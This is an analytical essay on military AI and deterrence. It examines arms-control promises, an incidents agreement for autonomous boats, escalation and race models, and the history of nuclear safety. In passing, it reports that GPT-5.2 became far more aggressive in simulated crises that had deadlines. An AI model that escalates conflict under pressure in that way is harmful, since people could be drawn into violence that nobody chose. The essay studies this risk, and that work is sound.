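In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contains the promise closest to responsible learning. Under it, states should test military AI throughout its life. If a system learns or updates continuously, they should use methods such as monitoring to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but not China or Russia. It is not legally binding and gives no state the right to inspect another's weapons.

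Nuclear promises are narrower but include both main rivals. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call this a valuable first step but describe progress since 2024 as modest. According to Perry World House, governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

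A promise about the launch decision also doesn't cover most of the work that leads up to that decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI had become integral to his command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. Scharre and Depp report, however, that the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority compared with intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Neither account suggests that the United States has broken its promise, but the promise would not much reassure a rival that worries about faulty warning software.

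Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader promise when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the American account in a television interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

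Under the first of those wordings, a crewless boat in a disputed strait could not fire at another boat without a person's approval. Under the second, it might be free to fire, because a clash between two small boats is hardly a major military action unless it spreads. China's more general account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). About a week after the interview, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

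Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each state might want its adversaries to keep people in control of their weapons, because a fully autonomous force could be even more dangerous than a hostile government. But if a state promised to do this, a rival could detect only some violations. If a boat fires one second after a contact appears, nobody approved that particular shot. If it fires after 30 seconds, a person may have approved it, or the software may have waited.

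The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a binding promise. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, went into the November 2026 conference with a proposal to start negotiating rules on machines that kill without human control.

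*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. A clear majority had earlier backed negotiations on a binding agreement by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", even after the other states had stopped insisting on a treaty. By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, but other reports agree on the outcome. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) adds that the United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Members now have two years to work on an agreement that may or may not be binding.

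Even a binding treaty might not let states check on each other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system after decades of talks. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. All three factors also apply to military AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory and changes faster.

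These promises still give officers and engineers a standard to cite when a superior wants to skip a test, and openly breaking them may damage a government's reputation. But they are weak evidence of responsible learning. A careless state can sign a declaration about as easily as a careful one, so signing does not meet the condition for a believable signal.

### An incidents agreement

A rival can judge how a weapon behaves at sea without knowing how it learned to do so. This is the main attraction of Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement. The 1972 agreement it copies followed years in which American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other and sometimes collided. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also met regularly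 to discuss incidents.

The agreement didn't limit the number or design of ships, so it needed no inspectors. A captain could see for himself when a gun was pointing at him. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards, although better relations between the two governments may also have helped.

Similar rules could work for some autonomous weapons. In the earlier example of the disputed strait, the exchange of fire began when one boat aimed its targeting radar at another that had drifted too close. Both states could agree that their crewless boats will not aim targeting radars at each other unless fired on. Each could build this into its boats as a fixed rule and test every new version against it. If a boat broke the rule, the other side's sensors would detect it within a second.

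Each side would also build up a record over time. After 300 encounters without a violation, a rival could be 95 per cent confident that violations happen in fewer than about 1 per cent of encounters. That holds only if the software stays the same. If the 300 encounters take place over a year of monthly updates, each version has a record of 25, which at the same confidence level rules out only violation rates above about 11 per cent. Earlier versions still provide some evidence, because the new one is probably similar, but frequent learning makes a clean record less informative.

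States could tell each other when they update their boats' software, without saying what has changed. Rivals would then know when to be more careful, and could keep their own boats farther away for the first few weeks. But a hostile state would also know when the software was newest and least familiar to the crews using it.

Accidents would be harder to explain than they were in 1972, when a naval officer could say why he had turned or opened fire. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI can fail in ways its owners can't easily explain or promise to prevent, which makes it harder to convince a rival that an attack was a mistake. They conclude that states should set up ways of communicating about such failures before deploying the weapons. Logs would help if a state was willing to show its rival what its sensors had recorded.

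An incidents agreement also can't restrain a state that deliberately harasses its rival, and it does nothing about drones that quietly follow missile launchers. Within those limits, it is the most practical of these measures, because each side can detect many violations without seeing the other's software.

### Fail-safe reviews

A state can also look for faults in its own nuclear systems before they worry a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent and comprehensive checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that human judgement remains central to decisions. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand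 nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review involving both groups could find faults that neither would notice alone.

Such a review could make a state's forces safer even if no other country heard about it, but it would do much less to reassure a rival. The findings would have to stay secret because they would describe weaknesses in nuclear forces. A rival would therefore know only that a review had taken place, and a careless state could announce one too.

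Nuclear powers could share more if they exchanged the questions their reviewers ask and kept the answers secret. The questions might include whether any learned model affects the warning that reaches the head of state, and who can approve a change to that model. Publishing such a list would reveal little about a state's weaknesses, and a rival might discover that it had never asked those questions about its own forces.

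Reviewers also have to allow for updates between visits. If a warning system receives new software every month and reviewers visit every five years, they will see one version in 60. They would do better to focus on how officials test and approve each update than on the version running when they arrive.

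## When one side is careful and the other drifts

A state can review its own systems and test every update while its rival does neither. The strong conclusion depends on the seventh premise, which is that responsible learning makes deterrence more stable even in that case.

The main objection is that stability is a property of the relationship between states, so one state can't create it alone. Horowitz's definition, for example, requires at least two countries to see the balance between them as stable. A state that behaves perfectly can still face a frightened rival with faulty weapons.

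This is true, but one side can still change the relationship. If both sides' weapons cause accidents, a state that prevents its own accidents removes part of the danger without the other's help. It is less clear what one side can do when the danger comes from the two sides reacting to each other.

### How far one side can calm a crisis

Suppose each side in a crisis answers the other's last move with one that is a fixed multiple of its size. A side with a multiple of 0.7 answers a move of size 10 with one of size 7. The crisis fades if the product of the two multiples is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the table, the rival begins with a move of size 10.

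| First side's multiple | Rival's multiple | Product | Rival's move ten rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 383 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 3.5 |

A careful side at 0.7 can contain a rival at 1.2, even though the rival answers every move with a bigger one. It can contain any rival below about 1.43 (1/0.7). Against a rival at 1.5 the crisis grows, but the rival's moves take about 14 rounds to double, compared with about two rounds when both sides are at 1.2. This gives the careful side about 12 more rounds for talks, which is 12 days if a round lasts a day but only 12 seconds if the weapons react every second.

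The model is a simple relative of one by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations for two countries' levels of arms, x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each country arms in response to the other (k and l), slows down as its own arms become a burden (a and b), and has grievances that do not depend on arms (g and h). The race settles down if (k/a) × (l/b) is below 1, the same condition as before.

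*Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions* (2022) applies similar reasoning to two states that keep imposing sanctions on each other. If there are no random shocks, either state can secure stability by lowering its own response or destroy it by raising its response without limit. If there are, a state cannot always secure stability by lowering its own response. The paper does not estimate any of these quantities for real states.

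Random variation can escalate a crisis that would fade on average. Suppose the rival's multiple is 0.6 in half of the rounds and 1.8 in the other half, which still averages 1.2. Against a careful side at 0.7, three high rounds in a row double the rival's moves (1.26³ ≈ 2.0), and the crisis has a one in eight chance of starting that way. Someone could open fire at that level, even though the crisis would probably have faded later.

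A drifting system may also start incidents without provocation. If the rival's faulty weapons add a new incident of size 10 in every round, the size of its moves levels off at 62.5 when the product is 0.84 (10/0.16). If both sides answered at 0.7, it would level off at about 20 (10/0.51). Care on one side would stop the crisis from growing without end, but leave it about three times as severe as it would be with care on both sides.

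Smith also points out that three states can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. Suppose each state responds with 0.6 times the combined moves of the other two. With only two of them, the moves would shrink quickly, but if all three start at 10, each responds with 12, then with 14.4, and so on. One state could restore stability by itself, but only by cutting its own multiple below one third.

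The evidence for such models is weak. Smith finds little sign that real military spending follows stable equations like these. India and Pakistan were a partial exception, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Spending can also rise on both sides for domestic reasons. Richardson called his equations a caricature in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), and said elsewhere that they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are therefore a doubtful guide to how governments behave, but may better describe weapons that fire without waiting for a person to decide.

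The model's most doubtful assumption for learning weapons is that the multiples are fixed. A rival that answers at 1.2 in March may answer at 1.5 after an update in April. A deadline may also raise its multiple, since GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's simulated crises when they had deadlines. A careful state would need to stay some margin below its calculated limit, but would not know how large to make that margin.

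### The price of a mild response

A side that always answers mildly may invite provocation. Suppose a rival gains 10 from a provocation of size 10 and loses 7 to the careful side's answer, so it comes out 3 ahead each time. To remove that gain, the careful side would have to answer at a multiple of at least 1, but it could then contain only rivals whose own multiple is below 1. No single multiple can therefore both deter a rival that provokes on purpose and contain one that overreacts.

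An experiment on a different kind of race suggests that people do respond to their opponent's behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They chose it more often after their opponent had, and tended to choose it when they were behind.

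A safe opponent made people more likely to play safe, which in one sense favours the careful side. But Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread, and unconditional safety was not the most successful strategy at any of the three risk levels. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the most successful players started safe and then responded to what their opponent did. The findings about opponents and race position need testing again, because they came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were not governments with weapons.

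A careful state could follow a similar rule by answering a first incident mildly and repeated ones more firmly. This works only if it can tell persistent drift from deliberate pressure, because a firmer answer to a faulty weapon may make matters worse. Better defences avoid that problem because they can remove the rival's net gain without the careful side raising its multiple. If they stop 40 per cent of provocations, the rival's expected gain falls from 10 to 6, less than the 7 it loses from the mild answer.

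### The race to field weapons early

Testing takes time, so a rival that skips it can field its weapons first. The table shows what one state gets from each choice. The second and third rows differ only in how much a hasty state gains over a careful one.

| The state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 | 0 |
| Haste, when being first brings a large advantage | 4 | 1 |
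| Haste, when accidents cancel much of that advantage | 2 | 1 |

If haste against a careful rival has a payoff of 4, haste is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore hurry and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that untested weapons have a one in five chance of an accident that lowers the payoff by 10. The expected payoff of haste against a careful rival falls to 2, so a state that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. Mutual care can then be stable, but so can mutual haste.

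In the second case, the decision depends on how likely the rival is to be careful. If that probability is q, care is worth 3q and haste is worth 2q + (1 − q), so care is better when q is above 50 per cent. A believable sign of the rival's care could therefore change the decision, but not in the first case, where haste would still be worth more.

Neither case supports the strong conclusion. A state that is sure its rival is hasty gets 0 from care and 1 from haste, so it would keep testing only if it valued something the table leaves out. For instance, it might expect the rival's untested weapons to fail in battle. If that raised the value of care against a hasty rival from 0 to 1.5, the state would do better to stay careful even when its rival did not.

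It is hard to settle which case describes autonomous weapons. Cobben and colleagues present the choice whether to limit these weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. But when they matched AI risks to standard games, each risk involving strategic choices fitted an average of about three games.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to treating the race for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every mental task) as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing underestimate its dangers even for the winner, and that a state can influence whether its rival races. Both points hold for weapons too, but the second is also a reason against one-sided care if a rival sees that care as a chance to get ahead.

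In a longer race, the outcome can depend on the size of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. They can race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

The incentive to be careful also depends on who an accident would harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of competing AI developers, only the developer that ignores safety risks a setback, which gives it a clear reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that harms everyone, and concludes that players may race as if the danger were not there, however large it is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000, whichever side goes first. A state then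 expects to lose 100 either way, so its choice depends only on the prize.

That reasoning holds only if the rival would go ahead anyway, and just as dangerously. If a navy's untested autonomous boat sinks one of its own ships, only that country bears the loss, but if the boat starts a war, both countries are harmed. The first kind of accident is more likely to make a hasty state slow down.

### What rivals know about each other

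*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how hostility and information affect such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with safety s succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

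When all capabilities are public, the race depends on the gap between the two leading teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety s and is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth roughly s − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of hostility between the teams. The second team therefore gives up once s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader can be no safer than that without losing the race. This limit is low when the lead is narrow or hostility is great.

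Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less hostility between teams makes every version of the race safer. Surprisingly, the safest version is the one in which teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would win.

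Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that when states learn their rivals' capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety drastically if it is narrow. Overall, public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

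In both models the information is about how capable the rivals are, not how careful. A state can make care more attractive to its rival by proving that it is careful itself, but it can also increase the danger by revealing that its lead is small. One document may do both, since a report that a drone passed 3,000 trials shows that its makers tested it and that they have a drone ready.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) finds a similar problem with warnings between laboratories. A warning about a hazard helps others guard against it, but also reveals to competitors that the laboratory has made progress. In the paper's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of accidents, and a confidential channel with equal rewards makes rivals less likely to speed up. This is a reason for militaries to report a dangerous software fault privately to a rival before announcing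 it publicly.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting until a technology is better understood. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, usually waits. A hostile state that is slightly behind is more dangerous, because it can still win by cutting corners on safety. The shared risk falls if that state catches up. A careful leader facing such a rival might therefore be safer with no lead, though few defence ministries would accept that.

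Fear of a rival can also persist after the rival is defeated. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some concern remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

### Why some states take less care

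States differ in how much they lose by waiting and in whom their rulers trust. Horowitz argues that autocrats who fear their own armies often promote officers for loyalty and keep rival forces to balance one another, which makes their armies weaker. With drones, a few loyalists could run a large force from a central command post, without relying on pilots who might turn their fighters against the palace. Horowitz expects such rulers to be wary of autonomous systems at first, because they dislike delegating power, but to embrace them later for the control they offer. In nuclear forces, automation would also leave fewer people who could refuse an order to launch.

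This gives autocrats a reason to automate, but not necessarily to automate carelessly. Rulers who fear a coup have good reason to worry about unpredictable software and the engineers who can change it. The distrust that leads them to replace soldiers may also lead them to control the machines tightly. That distrust may do more harm to testing, if engineers are afraid to report that a favoured weapon has failed.

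Democracies also accept dangerous arrangements. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he worried about "something foolish down the chain of command". A government that trusts its officers may delegate too much to them. A state's type of government is therefore some guide to where it is likely to take risks, but a poor substitute for evidence about how it tests and controls its weapons.

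### Whether drift could prompt an attack

A careful state might conclude that its rival's weapons will eventually start a war, and attack them first. This attack would be preventive (made because the danger is expected to grow) rather than pre-emptive (made because an attack seems imminent).

Suppose a war started by the rival's weapons would do the careful state 100 units of harm, and attacking now would do it 60. If the chance of such a war is 3 per cent a year, it is about 26 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰), so waiting has an expected harm of 26 and is better. At 10 per cent a year, the ten-year chance is about 65 per cent, and attacking seems better. But if there is an even chance that the rival fixes its weapons after two years, the expected harm of waiting falls to about 42, and the state should wait.

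Drift differs from a deliberate threat mainly in that the rival's leaders don't want their weapons to start an accidental war either, so a warning may persuade them to act. An attack would probably set off the faulty weapons it was meant to remove, and it could not destroy every copy of their software. These are strong reasons to expect the careful side to warn its rival privately and put more distance between their forces before it resorts to a preventive war.

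The careful state may be the more likely target. If its weapons improve quickly and reliably, the rival may fear that it will eventually be unable to defend itself. Patell and Guest discuss this fear in connection with very powerful AI, and note that experts disagree widely about whether it would lead to preventive war. The stronger state's promises have to hold after it has gained the advantage, when it would have less to lose by breaking them. Patell and Guest add that frightened governments might respond by developing their own AI recklessly. Careful learning by one side could therefore increase the drift on the other, even if nobody attacks.

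### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best historical case for one-sided safety is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries in Europe, where control over some of the weapons had been loose. The locks made it harder for a rogue officer, an ally or a thief to use a weapon, regardless of what the Soviet Union did with its own weapons.

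The benefit of this kind of care depends on how much of the danger comes from each side. Suppose each superpower has a 1 per cent chance a year of starting a war through an unauthorised launch. Over 40 years, the chance of such a war is about 55 per cent. If one side cuts its yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 36 per cent. If both do, it falls to about 8 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that one side's care can be well worth having even if most of the danger remains.

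American officials therefore wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, and described the idea publicly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The Soviet Union did develop strict controls, but its leaders had their own reasons to limit their officers' access to nuclear weapons, so it is hard to judge how much the American disclosure influenced them. The Soviet case also shows that an autocrat's distrust of soldiers can make weapons safer.

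Sharing the technology itself was harder. After 2001 the United States helped pay for the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but the law limited what it could share about warheads, and Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden off switch. A state that offers its rival safety software would probably meet the same suspicion.

Horowitz would like to find a modern equivalent of these locks, something that makes a rival's AI safer without making it more capable, but he says it is technically unclear how this would work. A lock does not help a missile reach its target, but a method that stops a drone from mistaking tractors for tanks also makes it better at finding tanks. Simple limits on where and when a weapon may fire are closer to a lock, and a state could share their design with less risk.

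In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because it can lead a state to field a more dangerous version than it would otherwise have dared to use. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk, and that level is lower when the rivals are more hostile. Bitter enemies are already willing to take large risks, so a safety improvement adds less to their recklessness. Hostile rivals may therefore have the best reason to share safety methods but be the least willing to do so.

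### Accidents in careful organisations

The careful side may also be less safe than it thinks. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of small failures. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a troubling number of close calls in organisations that took safety seriously.

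During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off.

Safety measures can create dangers of their own. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Such bombers watched the missile-warning radar there so that commanders could tell an attack on it from a broken communications link. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

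The opposing view is that training, backup systems and constant attention can keep dangerous technology safe. Its supporters can point out that no accidental nuclear war has happened. But the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb are too few to rule out an annual risk below about 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Horowitz leaves the question open. Someone who thinks luck prevented an accidental war will see more danger in adding AI to nuclear systems than someone who credits planning and skill.

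Learning weapons fit Perrow's description well because they are complex, they react fast, and their updates keep creating new combinations. The protections are also complex. For example, an automatic rollback might restore a version that treats a new allied aircraft as hostile.

A careful state's own errors limit how far it can offset a drifting rival. If it believes it answers at 0.7, it will expect to calm a rival at 1.2, because the product is 0.84. If hidden faults make it answer at 0.9 in a real crisis, the product is 1.08 and the crisis grows.
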